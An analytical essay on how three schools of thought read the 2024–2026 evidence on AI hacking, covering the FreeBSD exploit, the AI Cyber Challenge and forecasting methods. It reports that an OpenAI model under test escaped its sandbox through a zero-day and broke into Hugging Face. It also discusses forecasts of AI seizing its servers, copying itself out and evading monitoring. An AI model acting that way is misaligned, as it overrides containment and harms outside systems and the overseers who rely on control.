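# How AI pessimists, d/acc proponents and normal-technology advocates read the evidence on AI hacking, 2024–2026

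## The three camps and the terms of the dispute

AI hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find software flaws and break into computers through them. It includes attacks that people run with an AI system's help and those that an AI system carries out largely by itself. In 2024 the main public evidence came from a competition in which AI systems searched for bugs that the organisers had planted. By the summer of 2026 AI systems had found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software, a state-sponsored group had used AI agents for espionage, and a model under test had broken into an outside company's systems.

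Three groups of writers disagree about how to interpret the evidence on AI hacking. Pessimists think advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe unless people slow or control its development. Proponents of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, want to speed up the technologies that favour defence over attack. Advocates of the normal-technology view expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They would address its risks through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

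The three camps disagree mostly about AI systems that do not exist yet, so evidence rarely bears on the dispute. AI hacking is an exception because it is already happening, and researchers can count the flaws a model finds and the attacks it completes. Writers in all three camps had published claims about it by the middle of 2025, before most of the evidence came in, so those claims can be checked against what followed. It is harder to tell whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI may shift the balance towards either side, and that the size of any such shift will be hard to measure.

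### From a flaw to harm

FreeBSD is a free operating system whose NFS server lets other machines read and write files over a network. The code that checks messages sent to this server contained a mistake for 17 years. According to *FreeBSD VuXML*, the FreeBSD Project's catalogue of security issues, the code copied part of each packet into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it would fit. When a packet is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, which holds, among other things, the address of the code the computer will run next, so an attacker who controls the excess can control what the machine runs next.

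A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. It is called a zero-day as long as the software's makers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it.

The conventional tool for finding vulnerabilities is a fuzzer, which feeds a program masses of odd inputs until something makes it crash. In the FreeBSD case, an AI model that Anthropic had not yet announced, Claude Mythos Preview, found the vulnerability. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini confirmed this by email, according to flyingpenguin's sceptical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. A language model on its own only produces text, so to search an operating system it needs a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let it open files, run programs and keep going over many steps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* describes Anthropic's scaffold as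 a simple one that held the software and its source code, with instructions for each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file.

The next step is to write an exploit, working code that uses the vulnerability to do what the attacker wants. This takes a separate skill, since many bugs only crash a program, and turning a crash into control can take an expert weeks. For FreeBSD, the model strung together 20 fragments of code already on the machine and spread the chain over several packets. After several hours and hundreds of files, with no human help beyond the opening request, Anthropic had an exploit that gave full control of the server. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks concerned them more than anything else in Anthropic's internal testing.

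The number of machines the exploit threatened is less clear. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that an attacker could start as an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet. The FreeBSD Project agrees that an attacker can trigger the overflow without logging in, but says that only an authenticated user can run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the FreeBSD Project is right, the attacker first needs an account, which rules out most strangers.

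An attacker who has an exploit still has to carry out an intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual stages as reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement (moving from the first machine to others on the network) and exfiltration (copying the data out). Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) adds staying inside undetected, and points out that AI could merge the steps, so that attackers look for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months ahead. Any damage, such as stolen records, files locked for ransom or stopped machinery, comes last.

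Defenders can break this chain at every link. Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the makers, as Carlini did. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) announced a patch, or repair, on 26 March 2026 and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". A patch protects a server only once the administrator installs it, and attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was. For unpatched machines, a firewall can block strangers' packets, and giving each component only the access it needs limits how far an intruder gets. If these defences fail, backups can help restore lost data.

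Who holds the model also matters. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners because it controlled access. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so once such a model can find flaws like the one in FreeBSD, its developer cannot refuse users or monitor what they do with it.

### The offense-defense balance

Whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the offense-defense balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that in military studies, where the term originated, it refers to how much each side has to invest to win. The paper also reports a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that recurs in much of the later argument. A little more investment in cybersecurity tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, but more investment helps the defender when both invest a lot.

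A toy calculation shows how better tools for everyone can make software less secure for a while and then much more secure. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently. The attacker needs one flaw that he has found and the defender has missed. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single flaw, and 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10 for at least one of the ten. If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker has an opening about 9.5% of the time. If each finds half, the figure is 94%. If each finds 99%, it falls back to about 9.5%.

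The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good tools and that the defender immediately fixes every flaw he finds, everywhere it occurs. Both assumptions may be wrong. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws while the defender still finds only half, the attacker almost always has a way in. And if nobody can update a device, finding a flaw in it is practically the same as missing it. Much of the dispute over AI hacking is about how far these two assumptions hold, and for whom.

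### The record, 2024–2026

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign of late 2025, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the first documented cyberattack carried out largely by AI. In a paper that flyingpenguin dates to February 2026, Anthropic's researchers documented more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical account of Anthropic's new model. The same day, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to repair their software. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* gives an outside summary of the summer's most prominent incident, in which an OpenAI model used a zero-day to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment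 meant to contain it, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Date | Event | Step in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition: automated systems find and repair planted bugs | Finding, repair |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign largely through AI agents | Intrusion |
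| February 2026 | Anthropic's researchers report over 500 serious flaws in open-source software | Finding |
| 26 March 2026 | FreeBSD patches the file-server flaw | Repair |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, withholds it from general release and starts Project Glasswing | Finding, exploit, repair |
| July 2026 | An OpenAI model under test breaks into Hugging Face | Intrusion that nobody ordered |
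| By early October 2026 | Project Glasswing has three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply | Repair |

### Who is in each camp

The pessimists' most detailed statement is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues including Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the scenario, companies build superhuman AI within a few years, and in one of two endings the AI kills everyone. Hacking matters to the pessimists partly because a model that can break into other people's computers might also be able to escape from its owner's. A supplement, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), treats AI's skill at hacking alongside the chance that an AI will seize control of the servers it runs on.

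Mowshowitz, another pessimist, also reads the Mythos announcement in two ways. He thinks the danger to the world's software is real and that Anthropic was right to hold the model back. He also calls Mythos a large step towards AI that automates AI research, and concludes that "we are headed into existential danger".

Defensive accelerationism began with "My techno-optimism", an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The 10,000-word essay answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). A little over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summarised the idea as building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks each aim depends on the other, because where attack is easy, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone sets himself up as their protector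 and never steps down. The idea has found support beyond cryptocurrency. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, called it one of the most important ideas in the world, and the podcast 80,000 Hours reported that the incubator had launched a programme inspired by it.

Buterin shares some of the pessimists' fear. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if superintelligent AI looks close and dangerous. He has also suggested making owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it. But in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario lets the leading AI grow almost godlike while everybody else's defences fail to improve. He thinks computer security will ultimately favour defenders, and that one dominant AI is a danger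 even when its makers mean well.

The normal-technology view comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and develop it in a newsletter formerly called *AI Snake Oil*. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They most fear people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and the concentration of power that could follow if governments restricted the technology to a few companies to guard against a superintelligence that may never come.

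Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for arguing that businesses and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology, but they acknowledge that this argument does not apply to hacking. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they write that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore rests on the offense-defense balance, and they support it with the history of fuzzers, tools that have long outdone unaided humans at finding vulnerabilities. Anyone could download fuzzers, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that this change was painless, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. But they estimate that open-weight models are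 only months behind the best closed ones, so they think restricting access would help in the short term at most.

### Where the lines blur

Writers belong to these camps by what they have published, not by membership of an organisation, and those who agree on the main point can differ on much else. The camps also read and answer each other. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) posted Buterin's criticism to the forum LessWrong, where he and other pessimists debated it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own side hardened in 2024, when people sceptical of catastrophic risk came together over California's AI safety bill. Buterin does not fit that division well. He thought the bill's critics were wrong to call it a threat to open-source AI, but also that its focus on training costs would become outdated. All three camps want more transparency from AI companies or have said that it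 would help, so a writer's support for it is weak evidence of which camp they belong to.

Some influential people fit none of the three camps. The clearest case is Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has written about the field for decades. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he dismissed the launch as "very much a PR play". In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he suspects that the model's release was restricted because it is expensive to run, but he also says that "the truth is scary", because models from several developers are getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he then wrote with Barath Raghavan, sorts systems by whether anyone can patch them. Phones and browsers get updates quickly, but cars, electrical transformers and old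 banking systems often do not. Schneier and Raghavan expect the defence to come out ahead "eventually, probably", which a d/acc proponent could quote, but possibly after a few years of constant hacks, which a pessimist could quote.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, is harder to place for another reason. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he asks whether China's government would have let a Chinese company do what Anthropic did with Mythos, and then whether the American government would have, if it had as much control over AI as China's does. He takes the capability for granted and worries about which government gets to hold it.

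## What each camp predicted, and what would count against it

The claims the three camps had published by the summer of 2025 differ greatly in precision. Some include numbers and months. Others give only a direction, or a general principle from which readers have to work out a prediction. Vaguer claims are consistent with a wider range of evidence.

### Numbers and dates from the pessimists

The most exact forecast came from Dean, a Harvard computer science student and co-author of *AI 2027*. In April 2025 he estimated the best AI system's hacking horizon, a measure of skill, at six dates ending in December 2027. An AI with a hacking horizon of five hours can complete half of the tasks that would take a team of five top professionals five hours, without costing more than the team.

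Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. He fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores and compared it with the fastest human team's time on each problem, which ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Competition organisers pick problems that have a solution, but on a real target a team might have to try five approaches before one worked. Dean therefore divided by five, so a perfect score on problems of up to 25 hours became a time horizon of five hours. Because the benchmark cannot measure further progress after a perfect score, he assumed for 2027 that hacking skill would rise in step with AI's ability to speed up AI research.

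| Date | Hacking horizon | Cybench score | Chance of seizing some of its own servers | Chance of copying itself out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 40% | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 80% | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 100% | 1% | under 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | – | 5% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | – | 30% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | – | 80% | 30% |

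The last two columns give the chance that an AI succeeds if it tries. These estimates are based partly on a poll of ten people at an online AI security session. The respondents put the necessary skill at a horizon of roughly a year. Dean then lowered the chances to allow for the tighter security he expects by late 2027.

In Dean's forecast, the horizon grows fivefold during 2025, sixfold during 2026 and 40,000-fold during 2027. A sceptic who extended the 2026 trend for another year would predict 30 hours for December 2027, while Dean predicts 200,000. The two would agree until the end of 2026, so evidence from that year can show whether Dean read the trend correctly, but it can hardly test the much faster growth he expects afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecast up to 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends straight lines, while the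 later part depends on AI systems speeding up their own development.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking Dean's numerical forecast. It is for the best model inside a company, given ten attempts at each problem, and he expects such models to be ahead of the public ones. The forecast may therefore still be right even if public models fall short of it.

The scenario turns these estimates into a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In late 2025 the company finishes training Agent-1, a model whose training in coding and web browsing also makes it "a good hacker". OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026. In January 2027 the company's safety team finds that the next model, Agent-2, could hack into AI servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection, but the team cannot tell whether it would try to.

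AI 2027 describes no wave of hacking by Agent-1's users in 2026. Its entries for that year include turmoil for junior programmers, a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Hacking appears in the forecast mainly as a weapon between governments. In Dean's account, China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and by December American AI systems are slowing Chinese AI research by 40%. Dean also cites a 2024 workshop poll in which 21 of 27 participants expected some state to steal a leading American model before 2030. A fairly quiet year after the release of a capable hacking model would therefore be close to what Kokotajlo and colleagues described, though a reader who knew only that they expect catastrophe might count it as evidence against them.

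Their dates are looser than the title *AI 2027* suggests. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in their scenario. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that he should have listened to the person who wanted to call it *AI 2028*.

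The pessimists disagree about whether attackers or defenders will win. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that he thinks offence generally beats defence "in the relevant sense, for AI-related stuff". Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 America and China will approach a limit that favours defence. But even if defenders won completely in software, Kokotajlo could still expect catastrophe. He pointed out that France could secure its power grid against a superintelligent hacker and still lose, because it would also have to defeat an enormous army of robots.

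He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI development accelerates, and if at least one of them had an AI that people can trust. Both conditions are about the AI industry, and the hacking record has little bearing on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined the same discussion before reading Buterin's essay. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody had built, in advance, an AI he could use to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even Covid had not led to a shutdown of the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky did not mention hacking, but applied to hacking, his point implies that defenders will get serious tools only after attackers have done serious harm. A large repair effort that began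 before the attacks would count against that prediction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state their main claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim depends on someone building superintelligence and gives no date. The models that found bugs in 2026 are not superintelligent, so they bear on the claim only indirectly, as a sign of how fast AI is improving and how well its developers control it. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response to that scenario on MIRI's website, has similar priorities. It says that self-improving AI is the core danger, that the question of broad access distracts many people, and that only the scenario's "Race" ending, in which everyone dies, is realistic.

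Some pessimists go further and argue that the means hardly matter. Cody Albert, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thinks a superintelligence would choose a method that people cannot imagine. Nobody can rule this out, but no improvement in any particular defence, of software or anything else, would count as evidence against his view.

### Buterin's case for the defence

In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), Buterin agreed with security professionals that computer security is "pretty terrible", but he thought it was easy to understate the progress. As evidence, he noted that anyone who could hack into people's cryptocurrency wallets could anonymously take hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had not been stolen in over a decade. He also pointed to security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and web browsers, which keep an application from reaching the rest of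 a computer's files.

The essay is more a programme than a forecast. Buterin sets no date by which defence should win, and he insists that it will not win by itself. He says that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version solves, but only when people set out to solve it. This condition makes the claim hard to test, because after any failure a supporter can reply that people did not try hard enough. The only fair tests are therefore cases in which people clearly did try.

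Buterin also rejected an idea close to the normal-technology view, 17 months before Narayanan and Kapoor published theirs. He sees AI as a new type of mind that may overtake the human one, and he thought people who dismissed worries about AI tended to treat it as one more invention, like the telephone or the printing press.

In January 2025 Buterin listed three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague and persuading people to trust it. Each calls for its own defence. He thought techniques for defending computers were improving "to the point of making much better cybersecurity possible". These included sandboxing and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2026 he devoted another essay to formal verification.

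In the January essay, Buterin also offers a rule of thumb that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. He meant it as a warning about AI regulation, which he thinks can only buy time. Applied to hacking, the rule implies that a company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders about five years at best before anyone can run an equally capable one at home.

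Buterin made his strongest claim in July 2025, when he wrote that the "endgame" of cybersecurity is "very defense-favoring". He argued that programmers who use the best security methods leave fewer bugs per thousand lines of code than they once did, and that isolating programs from each other shrinks the amount of code people have to trust. He conceded that an attacker will find lots of bugs if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder. But he argued that once strong bug finders are openly available, developers will run them on each new version of a program and fix everything they find before releasing it.

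He accepts that two kinds of bug will survive. Some come from the difficulty of working out what people want a program to do. Others will remain in software where security matters little, because companies would rather use their gains to write more code. He thinks neither kind will let an attacker take control of the systems that keep people alive.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity, and parts of his argument are weak. His source for the falling bug rate is a survey he had an AI research tool compile. His argument is also about unreleased code. When someone fixes a bug in older code such as FreeBSD's, administrators still have to install the fix.

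Buterin has a reply to pessimists who doubt that defence will win in the end. *AI 2027* describes 100 million copies of a superintelligence that think 2,400 times faster than people. Buterin argues that if even they cannot write critical code without such flaws, superintelligence must be far weaker than the scenario supposes. He concludes that either defence works or the threat is smaller. Kokotajlo's comments point to a gap in this argument. In his scenario, the only AI systems able to do the work are planning to take over, and they could run many impressive-looking defence projects while leaving out the ones that would stop them.

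Buterin gave no date or probability for his July claim, but he wrote that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so the claim applies only when others do keep up. It would be wrong if everyone had bug finders of similar strength and developers used them, but flaws in critical software still let attackers in for years afterwards.

### Ordinary security as the answer

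On hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay resembles Buterin's argument. They expect AI to become mainly a tool for defenders, as fuzzers did, and they cite Google, which had added language models to the fuzzers it uses to test open-source software. They give no date by which this should reduce the number or size of attacks.

They also think that people can control AI systems with practices security engineers already use, such as giving an AI access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and stopping it automatically when something goes wrong. A pessimist expects these measures to fail against an AI that is much better at hacking than the people who set them up. This disagreement can be tested, but only where somebody has put the measures in place. If an AI gets out of a badly configured system, Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that nobody followed their advice.

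The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". This assumes that well-prepared societies can absorb attacks, and an attack that did lasting damage to a well-prepared country would be strong evidence against that assumption.

In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan points to a big gap between AI models and the products people build from them, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether the products are useful. Attackers also need tools that work, so someone who accepts this argument should expect striking laboratory results well before comparable damage. The inference is weaker for hacking than for most uses of AI because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for attackers.

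Beyond these points the normal-technology view is hard to test, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview. They complain that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. The pessimists' main forecast is therefore about an event that Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone has properly described, which makes it hard to bet on.

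Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call their worldview almost tautological, and say that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them. They also report that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which had disappointed some of their new readers. They find this strange, and write that anyone GPT-5 nudged towards their view may not have understood it.

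Writers rarely turn down support like this. Doing so means that an impressive model can't be evidence against their view, since a disappointing one isn't evidence for it.

### How much an observation is worth

An observation counts against a view to the extent that it was less probable on that view than on its rival. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(*E* | *A*) ÷ P(*E* | *B*)

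Here *E* is the observation, and P(*E* | *A*) is the probability of seeing *E* if view *A* is true. To update, a reader multiplies the prior odds of *A* against *B* by the ratio of P(*E* | *A*) to P(*E* | *B*). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the news. The absence of *E* then changes nothing either, because two views that make *E* equally probable also make its absence equally probable. So if Narayanan and Kapoor don't count GPT-5 as evidence for their view, they can't treat a better model as a test of it.

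The numbers in the following example are invented, because none of the camps has published probabilities for these events. A reader assumes that either the pessimists or the normal-technology advocates are right, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. "Mass damage" means harm on a scale nobody could dispute, within a year after a developer releases an open-weight model that can write working exploits.

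| Observation | Probability if the pessimists are right | Probability if AI is a normal technology | Ratio | Pessimists' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds thousands of serious bugs | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| AI finds no such number | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Mass damage within a year of open release | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| No mass damage in that year | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | about 34% |

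AI's discovery of thousands of bugs raises the reader's confidence in the pessimists' view only from 50% to 60%, because a normal-technology advocate also thought the discovery more likely than not. A failure to find them would have counted much more strongly against the pessimists. Mass damage is the better test because it would raise the reader's confidence to 91%, and a year without such damage would lower it to about 34%.

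If AI finds the bugs and no mass damage follows, the reader multiplies 1.5 by 0.53 and gets 0.79, or a pessimist share of 44%. That is slightly lower than the share he started with, even though the year's headlines may have seemed to favour the pessimists. The multiplication is valid only if the probabilities for damage already take the bugs into account, since an AI that finds thousands of flaws makes damage more likely on either view.

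The result depends heavily on which pessimist's numbers are used. A figure of 0.5 suits someone who expects open release to lead quickly to disaster. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-1 is released and no such disaster is described in 2026, so 0.1 might represent them better. With that figure, a year without mass damage lowers their share only from 50% to 49%.

Buterin wrote that a strong bug finder would find lots of bugs, so the discovery might also have a probability of 0.9 if d/acc is right. A reader who starts by giving each camp a one-in-three chance of being right would then raise the pessimists and d/acc to 37.5% each and lower the normal-technology view to 25%. The number of bugs AI finds doesn't help the reader choose between d/acc and the pessimists. That choice depends on what happens afterwards, especially whether defenders with good tools manage to fix the bugs.

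When a company announces that its model found thousands of bugs, readers have observed only the announcement. A company that sells AI models has reasons to make such an announcement whether its model is extraordinary or merely good, so the ratio is closer to 1 until someone outside the company checks the bugs.

### What people do with unwelcome evidence

People can lower their confidence in a view when they meet evidence against it. For example, a pessimist who began at 50% would acknowledge a quiet year and move towards 34%.

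A writer can also narrow a claim, giving up part of it and staying confident in the rest. Kokotajlo did this in response to Buterin's arguments. He granted that real events would probably be less clean than the sudden biological attack in *AI 2027*, and could imagine something more like a messy war. He still thought humanity's situation would be grim. Narrowing is fair as long as readers can see what the writer has dropped, but someone who does it after every setback may eventually hold a view that no longer conflicts with his opponents'.

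People can also absorb an observation, accepting it as true and fitting it into their view without losing any confidence. This is legitimate if they had already said it was likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a good AI hacker by the end of 2025, so they have no reason to change their minds when AI systems turn out to be good at hacking.

Buterin could also reasonably keep his view despite contrary evidence if he had stated a condition beforehand and it was not met. He expects defenders to win once everyone has strong bug finders. If attackers did well while a few companies kept the best tools for themselves and their partners, he could point out that he stated this condition in July 2025. That defense would no longer hold once equally good tools were available to everyone, which could take about five years by his own rule of thumb but only months by Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate.

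An explanation that a camp offers only after the evidence goes against it is an attempt to rescue its view. For example, a pessimist might give a probability of 0.5 to a quiet year after an open release, and then, when the year is quiet, say that attackers must be saving their exploits for a war. He may be right, but his estimate should already have included that possibility, along with every other way the year could be quiet. He shouldn't raise the probability afterwards unless he can show that the original estimate left something out.

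The other camps could also explain away evidence against their views. After a devastating attack, a normal-technology advocate could say that the victims had not been resilient enough, and a d/acc proponent could say that society had not invested enough in defence. Because these explanations could be given after almost any such attack, they would carry more weight if their proponents had specified in advance how much resilience or investment they considered sufficient.

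An explanation added to protect a view from contrary evidence can still become respectable if it leads to a new prediction. For example, if attackers are hoarding exploits for a war, they should use them when a major war comes. A major war without such attacks would count against both the explanation and the view it was meant to protect.

Finally, he can say nothing. Silence is hard to interpret, because people miss events, run out of time or work on something else. It means more when the event clearly bears on a claim the writer has made and he keeps commenting on similar events. A pessimist who writes about every AI break-in but never about a successful repair gives readers a skewed picture, whatever his reasons, and so does a normal-technology advocate who covers only exaggerated threats.

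### Claims and the observations that would hurt them

Few of these writers named a test for their own claims, so most of the observations in the last column are inferences from what they wrote.

| Claim | Camp and date | Precision | What would hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI reaches a hacking horizon of 5 hours by December 2026 (Dean) | Pessimist, April 2025 | Number and month, but for a company's internal model | The best models, internal ones included, fall far short at the end of 2026 |
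| The horizon then grows 40,000-fold in a year (Dean) | Pessimist, April 2025 | Number and month, with wide uncertainty | AI does most AI research, and hacking skill still grows only at its earlier pace |
| An AI can hack into servers, copy itself there and hide (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Pessimist, April 2025 | January 2027 in the story | Models far better than people at research still cannot do it |
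| Offence generally beats defence in AI-related matters (Kokotajlo) | Pessimist, July 2025 | No date or number | Defenders with weaker AI regularly hold off attackers with stronger AI |
| Society does not build defensive AI ahead of the harm (Yudkowsky) | Pessimist, July 2025 | General principle, with no mention of hacking | Defenders repair most critical software before attackers have comparable tools |
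| A laptop can do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier (Buterin) | d/acc, January 2025 | Number of years, "likely" | In 2031, hacking at the level of 2026 still takes a data centre |
| The endgame of cybersecurity favours defence (Buterin) | d/acc, July 2025 | Direction and a condition, no date | Critical software stays easy to break into years after everyone has strong bug finders |
| Automated bug-finding helps defenders (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Normal technology, April 2025 | Direction, no date | Damage rises and stays high although defenders use the same tools as attackers |
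| Ordinary security practice can control AI systems (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Normal technology, April 2025 | No number or date | An AI defeats limits that competent engineers had set up properly |
| Resilience is the best answer to catastrophic risks (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Normal technology, April 2025 | Recommendation | A well-prepared country suffers lasting damage that restricting access to a model would have prevented |

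## Finding bugs: competitions and early AI discoveries, 2024–2025

Claims that an AI "found" a bug can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. In a competition, an AI may recognise a bug that an organiser planted. Such finds are easy to score because the organiser knows the answer, but planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones. An AI may also confirm a bug after someone has shown it where to look, for example by passing on another tool's warning about a particular function. The hardest task is to discover a previously unknown bug in a large codebase, with no hint about which of its millions of lines are faulty.

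In many reported finds, a person did part of the searching. A researcher who gives a model one component of an operating system hasn't pointed to the bug, but has already done much of the work of finding it. What the AI produces also matters. Supplying an input that makes the program crash is much harder than writing that a function looks unsafe, and anyone can check the input by running the program on it.

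### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of these skills was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the challenge used real open-source software, whereas DARPA's previous contest of this kind, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs.

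For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers added new bugs to five widely used projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), they put the bugs into the projects' commit history, the record of every change to the code, and the systems had to identify the change that introduced each bug. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems together found 22 planted bugs and repaired 15. They also found one bug in SQLite that the organisers had not planted.

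Seven teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by competitors and organisers, counts 63 planted bugs in 48 scored challenges. In 16 of the challenges, a system had to search a whole project. The other 32 imitated a developer's request to add new code, and the system had to examine only the proposed change. These changes contained 30 of the planted bugs, and none that contained a bug was longer than 1,407 lines, so almost half of the planted bugs were in a small, known area. The systems also had to judge whether 13 warnings in the style of a conventional code scanner were correct, and five were false.

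| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real bugs found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports give lower percentages because DARPA first announced 70 planted bugs and later corrected the number to 63. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the bugs that teams identified, but it is 43 out of all 63 planted bugs. As a share of the 54 identified bugs, 43 is 80%.

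The share of planted bugs that teams repaired is the share they found multiplied by the share of those finds that they repaired:

semifinal: 22/59 × 15/22 = 15/59

final: 54/63 × 43/54 = 43/63

Between the two rounds, the share of bugs that the systems found more than doubled, while the share of found bugs that they repaired rose by only about a sixth. The systems repaired more bugs mainly because they found more.

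Real bugs are better evidence than planted ones, which organisers design for a machine to find. Every finalist found at least one real bug. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the teams had repaired 12 of those. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 repairs of real bugs, all in Java programs. The teams repaired none of the six real bugs in C, the language of most operating systems. DARPA then paid the finalists to examine more open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found another 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

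DARPA also advertised a low cost of about $152 per task, and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a bug. But any scoring result was counted as a successful task, including a correct verdict on a scanner's warning, and several teams could score for the same bug. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each different bug they found, planted or real. That figure overstates what a single system would cost per bug, because all seven searched the same code.

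#### What the scoring rewarded

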